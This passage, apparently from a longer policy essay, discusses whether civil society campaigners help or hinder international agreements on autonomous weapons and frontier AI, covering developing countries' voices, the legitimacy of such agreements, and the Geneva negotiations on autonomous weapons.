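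Poorer countries have a stronger voice on autonomous weapons than on frontier AI. In September 2026, Algeria called for binding rules on behalf of African states, and Brazil did so for a group of 47 states. Most scientists who sign letters about frontier AI are based in rich countries or in China, near the companies that develop it. Ebner and colleagues find that Latin American governments lack a common regional framework and technical expertise, and depend on foreign technology firms. Campaigners who claim to speak for humanity are easier to dismiss if people from much of the world had no part in writing their demands.

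### Do campaigners ask for too much?

Supporters of civil society's role say it gives an agreement legitimacy, because states are more likely to accept a rule as fair if people with no stake in any one government's advantage helped write it. They also say that groups that wanted the rule will watch for breaches afterwards. The *Landmine Monitor*, for example, reports on compliance with the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no standing inspectorate.

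Critics reply that campaigners lose little when the key states reject a text, since they can keep their principles and blame those states. A government that follows campaigners' advice may end up with a strict treaty among countries that posed no danger. Bayer wants negotiators to seek agreement only on preventing a global catastrophe, at least at first, and to set aside human rights and other contested values. She argues that organizations that avoid such questions, such as engineering standards bodies, cooperate more successfully.

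The record on military AI suggests that milder demands would not have been enough. The American declaration of 2023 contained no bans and was not binding, yet the United States still stopped working on it. In Geneva, the members removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, but the producers still refused to promise a binding result. They objected to being bound at all, so narrowing the list of banned weapons would not have satisfied them.

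The criticism is stronger for frontier AI, because a treaty among willing states would leave out most of the leading developers. Campaigners can still press for measures that don't depend on the US or Chinese governments, such as testing laws in countries where the companies want to sell. The Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons runs out in 2028, and by then supporters of a ban will have to choose between a text that Russia and the United States accept and a stronger one without them.
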